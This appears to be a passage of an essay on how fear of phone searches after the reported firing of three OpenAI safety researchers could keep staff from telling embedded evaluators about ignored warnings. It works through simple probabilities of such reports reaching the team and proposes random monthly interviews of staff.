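In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The three researchers have an interest in stressing this effect, and nobody has measured it, but even mild fear can deprive an embedded team of information.

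Suppose ten employees know that the company has been ignoring a serious warning, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of telling the evaluation team. The team has an 89 per cent chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each person's chance to 2 per cent, the team's chance falls to 18 per cent. If only three employees know, the same fear reduces the team's chance from 49 to 6 per cent. The team may not notice the difference, because frightened employees and employees with nothing to report both stay silent.

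Staff who fear a search may also stop recording doubts in internal messages, so even a team with access to Slack would find less there. The evaluators could still test monitors and read agents' transcripts, but they would have fewer clues about which ones to examine.

Evaluators can make speaking up less conspicuous by privately interviewing a random selection of staff every month and asking everyone the same questions. A meeting with the evaluators would then no longer suggest that someone had complained. For this to work, the company has to let the evaluators choose whom they interview.
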